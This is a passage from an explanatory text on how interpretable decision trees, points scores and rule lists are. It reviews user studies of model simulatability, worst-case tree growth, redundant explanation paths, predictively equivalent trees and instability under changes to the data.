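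A points score gives each feature a number of points, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as a linear model with this comparison added at the end. Doctors use a score called CHADS₂ to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or blood clot. A doctor can calculate the score during an appointment.

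Like any linear model, a score uses every feature for every patient, and the reader has to keep a running total. But it is very easy to work out how the total would change if one feature were different, because a diagnosis of diabetes, for example, always adds one point, whatever else is wrong with the patient.

This regularity limits what a score can express. No points score based on the loan tree's three questions can reproduce its predictions, as four applicants show:

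| Applicant | Missed a payment | Savings over 5,000 | Debt over 40% | Tree's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Default |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | Default |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repay |
| Dan | No | No | No | Repay |

Ana and Ben have one "yes" to each question between them, and so do Carla and Dan. The two pairs must have the same combined score, whatever the points are. But Ana and Ben would both have to reach the threshold for default, while Carla and Dan would both have to fall below it, so Ana and Ben's combined score would have to be higher. The tree avoids this problem because it can treat savings differently depending on the applicant's payment history.

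### A rule list for stroke risk

The seven-statement stroke list that Murdoch and colleagues cite comes from Letham and colleagues, who wanted an alternative to CHADS₂ that was as easy to use. Their data covered 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Of these patients, 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis.

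The features were age, gender and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions. The algorithm first collected about 2,200 candidate conditions for the rules, each common enough in the data and using at most two features. It then searched for an ordered selection that fitted the outcomes, with a built-in preference for short lists and simple rules. This is one of the resulting lists:

| Line | First condition that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year |
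|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and age over 60 | 58.9% |
| 2 | Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| 3 | Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| 4 | Blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% |
| 5 | Altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% |
| 6 | Age 70 or under | 4.6% |
| 7 | Everyone else | 8.7% |

A 68-year-old with diabetes and a past mini-stroke, but no condition from the first two lines, stops at line 3 with a risk of 23.8%. The list does not include diabetes. Line 6 gives a risk of 4.6% only for people of 70 or under who fit none of the five lines above, so it does not apply to this patient.

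A reader can also find weaknesses in the list by hand. The list gives a 65-year-old with hemiplegia and no other listed condition a risk of 58.9%. At 58, the same patient would skip to line 6 and get a risk of 4.6%, which is hard to believe. This may affect few real patients, since hemiplegia often results from a severe stroke and many of these patients would fit line 2.

Letham and colleagues compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had a stroke than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The rule lists averaged 0.756 and CHADS₂ scored 0.721. The comparison favours the lists somewhat, because they were trained on patients from the same database as the test patients, while CHADS₂ came from an older study of 1,733 people. CART and C5.0, which build decision trees greedily, had the same advantage as the lists, but their trees scored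 only 0.704.

A random forest, an ensemble of trees, scored 0.774. Averaging the predictions of many rule lists scored 0.775, but Letham and colleagues acknowledge that the average is no longer interpretable. Keeping to one readable list therefore lowered the score by about 0.02.

Murdoch and colleagues warn that retraining can change the rules, and their warning applies to this list. Letham and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained the model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time. Every list had seven lines, and many conditions appeared in several of the lists. They suggest that rule lists may be more stable than decision trees, which are known for changing completely after small changes in the data. But this was a mild test, because any two training sets shared three quarters of their patients. Training on patients from another hospital or decade could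 change the list much more.

If just two of the eleven defaulters with high debt and no missed payments in the loan tree's data had repaid, their leaf would predict repayment, as the neighbouring leaf does. Debt would then make no difference to any prediction, and a reader of the new tree might conclude that the lender could ignore debt.

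## What experiments show about people simulating models

Hase and Bansal's students predicted models' outputs without seeing inside the models. Other researchers have shown people a whole model and asked them to work through it. Their results mostly support the view that small decision trees are easy to follow, but give less support to the idea that people make better decisions with a model they can follow.

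### Trees compared with other models

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and had each work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, participants worked out a yes-or-no output for one input, then said what the output would be after a small change to one feature. The features stood for nothing and had names like "a" and "b", so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the subject. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the change altered the output half the time, so someone who guessed, or who assumed that the change never mattered, would score about 50%.

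The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had genuinely tried:

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better with the tree than with the other two models, by a margin far too large to be chance. They did better with logistic regression than with the network on the changed input, but on the original input the gap between those two could easily be chance. With the network and a changed input, people did not do significantly better than guessing.

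Guesses on yes-or-no questions are right about half the time, so these scores overstate how many people could follow each model. If everyone who couldn't work through a model guessed, 77% correct on the tree would mean that about 54% had worked through it, compared with 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. These estimates are rough, because some people make mistakes without guessing, but they suggest that a large minority couldn't follow even the tree.

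Some of the trees may have been too big, since the researchers let them grow without a depth limit. To compare the work that different models require, they counted the operations a computer carries out to produce one output, rather than measuring the size of the whole model. In a tree, each test on the path takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and choosing a branch. Another two complete the prediction, so a path of five tests takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32.

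Participants took longer as the number of operations rose. They also made more mistakes, though this trend was clear only for trees. The number of operations varied less among the logistic regressions and among the networks, which may have hidden a similar effect. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and simulating a network sometimes took over half an hour. No tree or logistic regression in the study needed that many operations, so it is unclear whether people failed because the calculation was long or because of something else about networks.

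The way each model appeared on screen also favoured the tree. Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram and the logistic regression as a worksheet, with a multiplication for each feature, a sum, and a formula they could type into a search engine to get the final probability. The network repeated this worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer. (The paper's text gives the network one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet it reproduces has two hidden layers.) The experiment therefore compared reading a diagram with doing long arithmetic, as well as three kinds of model. A logistic regression with whole-number points, like the CHADS₂ stroke score, would have spared participants the decimals and might have come closer to the tree.

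When the inputs changed, the number of correct answers fell by 13 for the logistic regression and by 57 for the network. Participants could look at their earlier worksheet but had no boxes for filling in a new one. In a logistic regression, as in a points score, the reader only has to adjust the total, while in a network, changing one feature can alter every hidden unit and can switch a unit from zero to a positive value.

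Rules and decision tables are closer competitors to trees than arithmetic is. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared trees with rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of answers and give a prediction for each. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, the results favoured tables in which every case fits exactly one entry. The loan tree's four-row table is an example.

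Other comparisons favour trees. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables for games. Huysmans and colleagues had used credit scoring instead. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 50 students compared pairs of models and judged trees more understandable than rules, but they were only giving opinions and didn't have to use the models.

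Familiarity may explain some of the appeal of trees. In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), two domain experts tried a system with several views of a tree ensemble. Both found the ordinary tree diagram more familiar and easier to understand, and used it to check what they had found in the other views. Two people are weak evidence, but this explanation is consistent with tables doing best in the experiment whose participants had no experience with either format.

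### Which kinds of size make a model hard to follow

Early evidence on whether bigger models are harder to follow was thin enough for researchers to read it in opposite ways. Piltaver and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson's study as showing that people find complex models less understandable. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, cite the same study as showing that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable.

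Piltaver and colleagues tried to separate the length of a path from the size of the whole tree. They used trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects, using features like feathers and the number of legs. Their 69 respondents were computing students, university staff and researchers, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. Most of the questions belonged to four tasks:

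| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the tree to give another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property that some members of a class have | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question. For the classification task, the researchers made 18 comparisons between questions that differed in this depth but used trees with the same number of leaves and the same number of branches per test. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 comparisons, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16. Accuracy didn't change, since almost everyone answered correctly. Extra leaves also slowed people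 down, but only when the question wasn't trivial.

Respondents also rated how comprehensible each of 11 whole trees was. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with depth. This fits Lipton's suggestion that simulatability might have two subtypes, because the work of reaching one answer depended on path length, while the impression of the whole tree depended on the number of leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using the number of leaves as the measure for the whole tree and depth as the upper limit for a single prediction.

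Piltaver and colleagues' evidence has some weaknesses. All the trees were small, and on average respondents rated none of them as difficult. In the task about changing an animal's class, respondents had to click once for each level of the tree, so deeper questions would have taken longer even if they were no harder. The subject was also familiar, so respondents could tell that an animal with feathers was a bird without using the tree. That familiarity could help explain why they classified almost perfectly while nearly a quarter of Slack and colleagues' participants gave the wrong answer, though Piltaver and colleagues' respondents also had more technical training and smaller trees.

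The data-mining experts did much better than the students on the harder tasks. They were right 96% of the time about changes to an animal's class, compared with 83% for the students, and 89% of the time about unusual properties, compared with 64%. The experts presumably knew no more about animals than the students did, so their advantage probably came from practice at reading trees.

Presentation also affected which trees respondents preferred. When comparing pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a four-leaf tree to a ten-leaf tree by an average of 1.92, a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Each figure comes from a single question, but the figures suggest that a badly drawn small tree could be harder to read than a well-drawn larger one. The wording of questions also mattered, as respondents took longer and made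 more mistakes when a statement contained a negation. This had a bigger effect than making the tree larger or the question deeper.

Lage and colleagues studied unordered rule sets instead of trees. They told participants that a machine-learning system had learned which foods or medicines suited various aliens, and gave them the system's rules. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. In three separate tasks, they chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules, checked a suggested one, and said whether a change to the alien's circumstances would make a suggestion right or wrong.

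The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand so that they could vary different kinds of complexity:

- length, with between 2 and 10 rules, and 2 or 5 items in each rule's output
- new concepts, with between 1 and 5 of them
- repetition, with the alien's observed features appearing between 2 and 5 times in the rules

Here, a new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. A lender might define "overstretched" as high debt and low savings, and then use that word in several rules.

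Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, while each extra rule added about one second and each extra item in the outputs about two. Repetition added one or two seconds, which could be due to chance. The ranking of these effects is less certain than it looks, because the researchers tested length, concepts and repetition on separate groups of people. The paper's text and its table of results are also inconsistent about whether length had a significant effect in the medical version or only in the food version.

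People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the whole combination each time than when they used a named concept defined elsewhere. Lage and colleagues had expected the named concept to save time, since people could read its definition once and then use the name. People may have found it easier to read one long line than to look up a definition. But these concepts were new and artificial, unlike a pattern a cardiologist recognises at a glance on an electrocardiogram. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster, so the delay may come mainly from having to learn the concept.

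None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably coped with harder rules by taking more time. A doctor or loan officer in a hurry might make more mistakes. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mostly because the others did not answer every question correctly in either of two short practice rounds. Many people may need more than a brief tutorial to use even a short rule set reliably.

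In this study, people took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changes than to do plain simulation, and they were less accurate. Slack and colleagues' participants, by contrast, spent much less time on the changed input than on the original one, because they had already worked through the model and could reuse their results. The difficulty of a counterfactual question therefore depends on how much of the work a person has already done.

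Lakkaraju and colleagues' method discourages overlap between rules, partly to make them easier to read. Lage and colleagues found that repetition had only a small effect, and they suggest that designers of rule sets should worry more about length and new concepts. But their experiment didn't test overlapping rules that conflict.

### Predicting which tree people will understand

An algorithm that searches for readable trees needs a way to score readability. The number of leaves correlated very strongly with the ratings Piltaver and colleagues collected, but a leaf that almost no cases reach counts as much as one that most cases reach. They therefore proposed a measure that adds up the branches at every test on the way to each leaf and gives more weight to leaves with more cases. In a tree where every test has two branches, this equals twice the average number of tests per case. Its correlation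 with the ratings was 0.94, slightly below that of the leaf count, but the difference means little with only 11 trees.

Researchers can also run user studies while an algorithm is searching for a model, as Lage and several co-authors did in 2018 with a method that tries to keep the number of studies small. Slack and colleagues report that the measure that worked best for trees varied between datasets, which counts against using one formula for every tree. The number of nodes might be a good guide in one case and the average path length in another.

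Asking a language model is cheaper than testing people. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which studies decision trees that choose the picture quality of streamed video, uses a language model to compare two trees for comprehensibility. Another prompt, which requests a revised tree, lists a small number of layers and consistent features within each layer as signs of comprehensibility. These criteria are sensible, but a language model's verdict isn't a test of whether people can follow a tree.

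Counting leaves can be misleading when the tests become more complicated. *Literati* (2026) replaces the single cut-off in an ordinary test with a more flexible function of the feature, which allows a smaller tree to fit the data equally well. On a dataset about rice, a tree with 20 leaves matched the training accuracy of an ordinary tree with 40, making it much more interpretable by the usual measures. However, Lage and colleagues found that people slow down when they have to process a new concept, so the more complicated tests might take up some of the time saved by the smaller tree. Measuring how much would require an experiment with readers.

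In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues look for the best subset of a tree's rules to teach to people who will then classify cases themselves. More rules give people more knowledge but risk overloading them. A subset that people can apply well may be more useful than the full tree, but they can't always use it to work out what the full tree would predict.

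### Whether following a model helps people use it

Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who might work through a model to check that it calculated a client's risk score correctly, and to argue about how much small changes in the client's details would alter the score. Someone deciding whether to act on a prediction also needs a sense of when the model is wrong.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether an understandable model provides this. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood, and all of them saw the same eight features of each flat. Four groups had the help of a linear model that used either two or all eight of the features, with its weights either visible or hidden.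 These groups saw the same predictions for nearly all the flats. A fifth group had no model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After some practice, they guessed what the model would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average results for ten ordinary flats:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between their estimate and the model's | Error in their estimate of the price |
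|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people simulated the model best when it had two features and visible weights. Their guesses were still off by $132,000 on average, although they could have calculated the model's prediction from what was on the screen. With eight features and visible weights, people did worse than those who couldn't see the weights.

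Better simulation did not change how closely people followed the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the simple, visible model more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, but they found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have helped people on these ordinary flats, because the model was more accurate than they were. Participants in the first experiment said they were slightly more confident in the simple, visible model, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

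The most surprising result came from two unusual flats at the end. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this weight had the information to spot the problem, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than the estimates of people who couldn't see the weight. For the other flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made larger errors in their own estimates, and people with any model did worse than people with none.

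The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Perhaps people who had already formed an opinion of a flat were more likely to notice that it was odd.

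The fourth experiment tested this explanation. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, and some saw a message pointing out that a flat was unusual. People with visible weights were again less able to correct the model unless they saw the message, in which case they did as well as the others. The researchers suggest that the weights overloaded people with information and drew their attention away from the flat itself. People who had guessed the model's price accurately may also have stuck too closely to their guess, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the problem remained when nobody had to guess.

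These findings concern members of the public using a linear model, and in the first two experiments the evidence about mistakes comes from only two flats. Experts might do better, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists placed too much trust in two interpretability tools, one of them based on GAMs. The experiments also suggest easy remedies. A designer can ask for the user's own estimate first, or flag unusual cases.

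A decision tree might help people more when the mistake is visible on the path through the tree. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) uses small trees to explain a digital assistant's suggestions. Some suggestions depend on relevant facts, such as obstacles on the way to the goal, but participants should ignore suggestions that depend on a red herring, such as rush-hour traffic. A person who reads the path can see that the reason is bad. The price model's mistake was harder to spot because counting bathrooms is reasonable for most flats, and the reader had to notice that this flat was an exception.

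People may also reject a model that they can follow. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish a model's comprehensibility from its plausibility. They measure comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make in applying the model, and define plausibility as how willing people are to accept it as an explanation. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but nobody has a reason to believe it.

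In one study, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments about how convincing they found rules in four subject areas. There was no evidence that they preferred shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones. This doesn't contradict Lage and colleagues, who measured how quickly people could use rules, not how convincing they found them. A designer who shortens a rule to make it easier to apply may therefore make it less persuasive.

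The preference for longer rules may not reflect good judgment. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate it to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge two things together as more probable than one of them alone. For example, someone might find a rule that predicts default from a missed payment and a lost job more convincing than one that uses only the missed payment, even if losing a job made no difference to defaults in the lender's records.

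## How decision trees outgrow their readers

The trees that Piltaver and colleagues showed to people had at most 11 leaves. Learning algorithms often produce much larger ones. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trained trees on public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) searches for an optimal tree, and the researchers limited its depth to six. ITI had no such limit, although it prunes branches to keep its trees shallow. These are some of the results:

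| Dataset | IAI: leaves | IAI: accuracy | ITI: depth | ITI: leaves | ITI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 64 | 58% | 46 | 2,429 | 68% |
| Bank | 57 | 88% | 19 | 734 | 86% |
| Mortality | 56 | 74% | 26 | 433 | 76% |
| Recidivism | 53 | 61% | 15 | 306 | 51% |
| Splice | 4 | 50% | 88 | 89 | 55% |
| Mushroom | 20 | 100% | 5 | 12 | 100% |

ITI's tree for the letter dataset has 4,857 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. At ten seconds a leaf, a person would need almost seven hours just to read it. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, find it hard to imagine that anyone would consider a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five.

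Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a depth of 12 would be enough for 2,429 leaves. The letter tree's longest path has 46 tests because the tree is lopsided.

The splice tree is even more lopsided. All 88 of its tests are on its longest path, so it must be a single chain in which each test sends some cases to a leaf and the rest to the next test. This makes it equivalent to a rule list with 88 rules and a default.

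The larger trees were not reliably more accurate. ITI's letter tree beat the smaller one by ten percentage points, but its recidivism tree was ten points worse than an IAI tree with about a sixth as many leaves. The two programs also search differently, so size may not be the only reason for these gaps. Still, some of the extra tests probably fit chance patterns in the training data and could be removed without losing accuracy.

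### Simple patterns that need large trees

Some growth is unavoidable because no small tree can represent certain patterns, even some that a person can state in a sentence. Suppose a lender groups warning signs into k pairs and predicts default for anyone who has both signs in at least one pair. The first pair, A₁ and B₁, might be a missed payment and low savings, and the second pair, A₂ and B₂, a recent job loss and high debt. A rule set needs only k short rules: "A₁ and B₁", "A₂ and B₂", and so on.

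A tree might test A₁ first, and then B₁ if the applicant has A₁. Applicants with both signs get a prediction of default. The tree has to check everyone else for the second pair, but these applicants are now in two places: some don't have A₁, and others have A₁ but not B₁. Branches of a tree never rejoin, so the tree needs a separate copy of all the remaining tests in each place. If T(k) is the number of tests for k pairs, then

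T(k) = 2 + 2T(k − 1), with T(0) = 0, which gives T(k) = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2

Two pairs take 6 tests, three take 14 and ten take 2,046.

Testing the signs in a different order can't prevent this growth. Applicants who have exactly one sign from each of the k pairs can have 2ᵏ different combinations of signs, all of which lead to a prediction of repayment. To rule out default, each applicant's path must test the sign that the applicant lacks in every pair. Two applicants with different combinations lack different signs in at least one pair, so they can't end at the same leaf. With ten pairs, the tree therefore needs at least 1,024 leaves for repayment alone.

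A tree grows less when the rules it represents share conditions. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) gives an example of two rules that have three conditions each and share two of them. A tree needs a depth of four to represent them, one more than the length of either rule. It can test the two shared conditions first and then the other two, which takes only four tests in total, although Chiu suggests that it would have to start with a condition the rules don't share.

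The worst case for a tree is parity, where the prediction is "yes" when an odd number of n yes-or-no features are present. Changing any one feature changes the prediction, so every path has to test all n features and the tree must have 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. A greedy algorithm would also have trouble finding the tree. If all combinations are equally common, splitting on any one feature leaves both groups evenly divided between "yes" and "no", so no first test lowers the impurity.

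Slanted boundaries are more common in practice than parity. An ordinary test compares one feature with one cut-off, so on a plot of two features it can only draw a vertical or horizontal line. The loan tree avoided this problem because someone had already divided each applicant's debt by their income. If debt and income were separate features, "debt over 40% of income" would be a slanted line, and a tree could only approximate it with a staircase of small steps.

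Suppose the cases fill a square evenly and the diagonal separates the two predictions. The tree divides the square into m vertical strips of equal width and makes one horizontal cut in each, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. This takes 2m − 1 tests and gets 1/(4m) of the cases wrong, so the error is 5% with nine tests and 1% with 49. A linear model can represent the same boundary exactly with one subtraction.

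Trees also grow when the prediction changes several times as one feature increases, because each change needs its own cut-off. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) show an artificial two-feature dataset for which an ordinary tree needs six tests and a depth of four. Two tests are enough if each can send several separate ranges of a feature down the same branch. Upadhya and Cohen argue that repeated tests of a feature along a path make it harder for people to understand what the tree has learned about that feature.

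### Tests that make no difference

Even a single path can mislead a reader about the reason for a prediction. In the lender's tree for two pairs of warning signs, an applicant who has every sign except B₁ follows a path with four tests. A₂ and B₂ are enough to guarantee the prediction of default, but a reader would naturally give all four answers as the reason. With ten pairs, a path can have 20 tests even though two of the answers guarantee the prediction. Izza and colleagues use this pattern to show that a path can be longer than the real reason by any amount.

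We can find unnecessary tests by removing an answer from the path and checking whether the remaining answers still rule out every leaf with a different prediction. In the example, the applicant can reach a leaf that predicts repayment only if she lacks A₂ or B₂, so her answers about the first pair are unnecessary.

Izza and colleagues ran this check on their trees and found that, on average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary test. IAI's tree for a textbook dataset about when to play tennis has a path that tests for high humidity and then for an overcast sky. The tree makes the same prediction for every overcast day, so the humidity test is unnecessary.

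Small trees can also contain unnecessary tests. ITI's tree for the "spect" dataset has only eight leaves, but paths with unnecessary tests cover 98% of all possible inputs. In the enormous tree for the "letter" dataset, only 6% of the paths contain an unnecessary test. Making a tree smaller therefore doesn't guarantee that its paths give concise reasons.

Searching for the best possible small tree does not help either. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) examined published trees from algorithms that do this and found unnecessary tests in 55% to 75% of the paths. One path had five tests when two would have been enough. They also proved that some patterns make unnecessary tests unavoidable. For example, if the prediction is "yes" whenever any of m features is present, every accurate tree has a path that finds m − 1 features absent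 before it reaches one that is present, even though that last feature alone is enough to justify the "yes".

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having concise explanations. A tree can still be simulatable, because someone who follows a path with unnecessary tests still gets the right output. But that person may misunderstand why the tree made the prediction. A doctor, for example, might concentrate on symptoms that made no difference. Software can remove the unnecessary tests, which never took more than 5.4 seconds per tree in the 2020 study.

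### The cost of finding the shortest reason

A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for a prediction if it guarantees that prediction whatever values the other features have. Removing unnecessary features one at a time leaves a sufficient reason that needs all its remaining features, but a shorter one may exist. In an example from Izza and colleagues, features 1 and 3 are sufficient for a prediction, and so are features 2, 3 and 4, but neither set is still sufficient if a feature is removed.

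Finding the shortest reason is much harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree's prediction has a sufficient reason of at most a given size. The same problem is easy for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. One can rank the features by how strongly they support the prediction and check whether the top few are enough.

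For multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Even checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient is hard for these networks, but easy for trees and perceptrons.

These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as models get larger. A computer can still try every combination of features when a prediction depends on only a few. But a person has little chance of finding the shortest reason in a large tree by eye.

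Finding an approximate reason can be harder than finding an exact one. A set of feature values is an approximate reason if the tree makes the same prediction for, say, 95% of the inputs that share those values. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, under a standard assumption, no method can always find such a reason quickly, even if the reason only has to be one from which no feature can be removed. That version is easy when the guarantee is 100%.

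### Different trees with the same predictions

Two trees can look different and still make the same prediction for every input. Suppose a lender predicts default only for applicants who have missed a payment and have low savings. A tree can test either condition first. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent and shows that the arbitrary order of the tests can matter to people who use the trees.

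Suppose a lender knows that an applicant has high savings but doesn't know her payment history. The lender can't get past the root of the tree that starts with missed payments, but can use the tree that starts with savings to predict repayment immediately.

The order of the tests also affects which feature seems more important. A common measure of a feature's importance is the fall in Gini impurity that its tests produce. Suppose each of the lender's two conditions is true of half the applicants, independently of the other. A quarter of the applicants meet both, so the impurity starts at 0.375. The first test lowers it by 0.125 and the second by 0.25. The feature tested second therefore seems twice as important, and swapping the tests reverses the ranking without changing any prediction.

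McTavish and colleagues looked for equivalent trees among all those that score almost as well as the best one, taking both errors and the number of leaves into account. The COMPAS dataset on rearrests had about 12,785 of these near-optimal trees, but they represented only 2,135 different functions. A dataset on whether people would accept a coupon had 666 trees and 55 functions. Most of the duplicates were trivial. Removing these left 3,913 trees for COMPAS, so nearly 1,800 duplicates were harder to spot.

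McTavish and colleagues propose converting each tree into a minimal formula of conditions joined by "and" and "or", which removes the order of tests and any unnecessary conditions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) objects that this method can take exponential time and can give incorrect answers about whether two trees are equivalent. It offers faster algorithms for the same tasks, but still accepts that many near-optimal trees are equivalent.

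### What changes when the data change

Small changes in the training data can change a tree greatly, because a few records can decide which test becomes the root. In the lender's 100 records, the test for missed payments became the root because its impurity was 0.343, lower than the 0.382 for debt. If four of the 24 defaulters who had missed a payment had always paid on time, with their other details unchanged, the impurity for missed payments would rise to 0.384 and debt would become the root. The algorithm would then divide different groups of applicants, so all the tests below the root could change too.

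Tests further down the tree are usually more fragile because they depend on fewer cases. The letter dataset has fewer than eight cases per leaf of ITI's tree, so one or two cases could easily change a prediction or a cut-off.

This instability limits what people can learn about the world from a tree, but not what they can learn about the model itself. An auditor can still use the loan tree to see how the lender made its decisions, even though a slightly different sample might have produced a tree that tests every applicant's savings. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes under reasonable changes to the data or the model.

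The counts from McTavish and colleagues suggest that the problem exists even when the data stay the same. If about 2,000 different functions fit the COMPAS data almost equally well, the choice of one tree is partly arbitrary, and so is any explanation of rearrests drawn from it. Some apparent instability is harmless, though, because a retrained tree with a new root may be equivalent to the old one. Comparing the two trees' predictions helps show whether the model has changed.

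### Can a deep tree be harder to understand than a neural network?

Lipton suggests that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, and parity is a clear example. For 20 features, the tree needs more than a million leaves, while a network needs only 20 hidden units. If s is the number of features present, the units calculate max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and so on up to max(0, s − 19). The prediction is the first result, minus twice the second, plus twice the third, and so on with alternating signs. A reader can understand the whole network from this description but couldn't read the whole tree. The network on the earlier worksheet is the version for two features.

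The example is artificial, because training rarely produces such tidy weights. Even here, a person can work out one of the tree's predictions with only 20 simple tests, but needs arithmetic to work out the network's. Slack and colleagues' participants also did better with trees than with small networks. Lipton's claim is therefore convincing about surveying a whole model, but much less so about working through it for one case.

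Problems about sufficient reasons are harder for networks than for trees, but this doesn't contradict Lipton. The results concern how quickly the work grows as each kind of model gets larger, so a particular large tree could still be harder to understand than a particular small network.

### Whether there is a maximum readable depth

Researchers often limit the depth of trees to keep them readable, but they choose different limits. Chiu reports that Athey and Wager use trees of depth two in their examples. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, are interested in depths of about four or less. Izza and colleagues limited IAI to a depth of six, and Billa and colleagues set the same limit for their trees. A full tree with two branches per test has 4 leaves at depth two, 16 at depth four and 64 at depth six.

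These limits are practical choices, and researchers have not agreed on the point at which readers can no longer follow a tree. Izza and colleagues instead defend their limit by reporting that a lower one would not have improved accuracy and a higher one would usually have increased the share of paths with unnecessary tests.

Limiting depth also does little to control a tree's size if each test can have more than two outcomes, as in Park and colleagues' method. A tree of depth four can have up to 81 leaves with three branches per test, compared with 16 with two. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their trees have more leaves than the other single trees in their comparison, and they recommend the method for people who care more about short paths than about a small tree.

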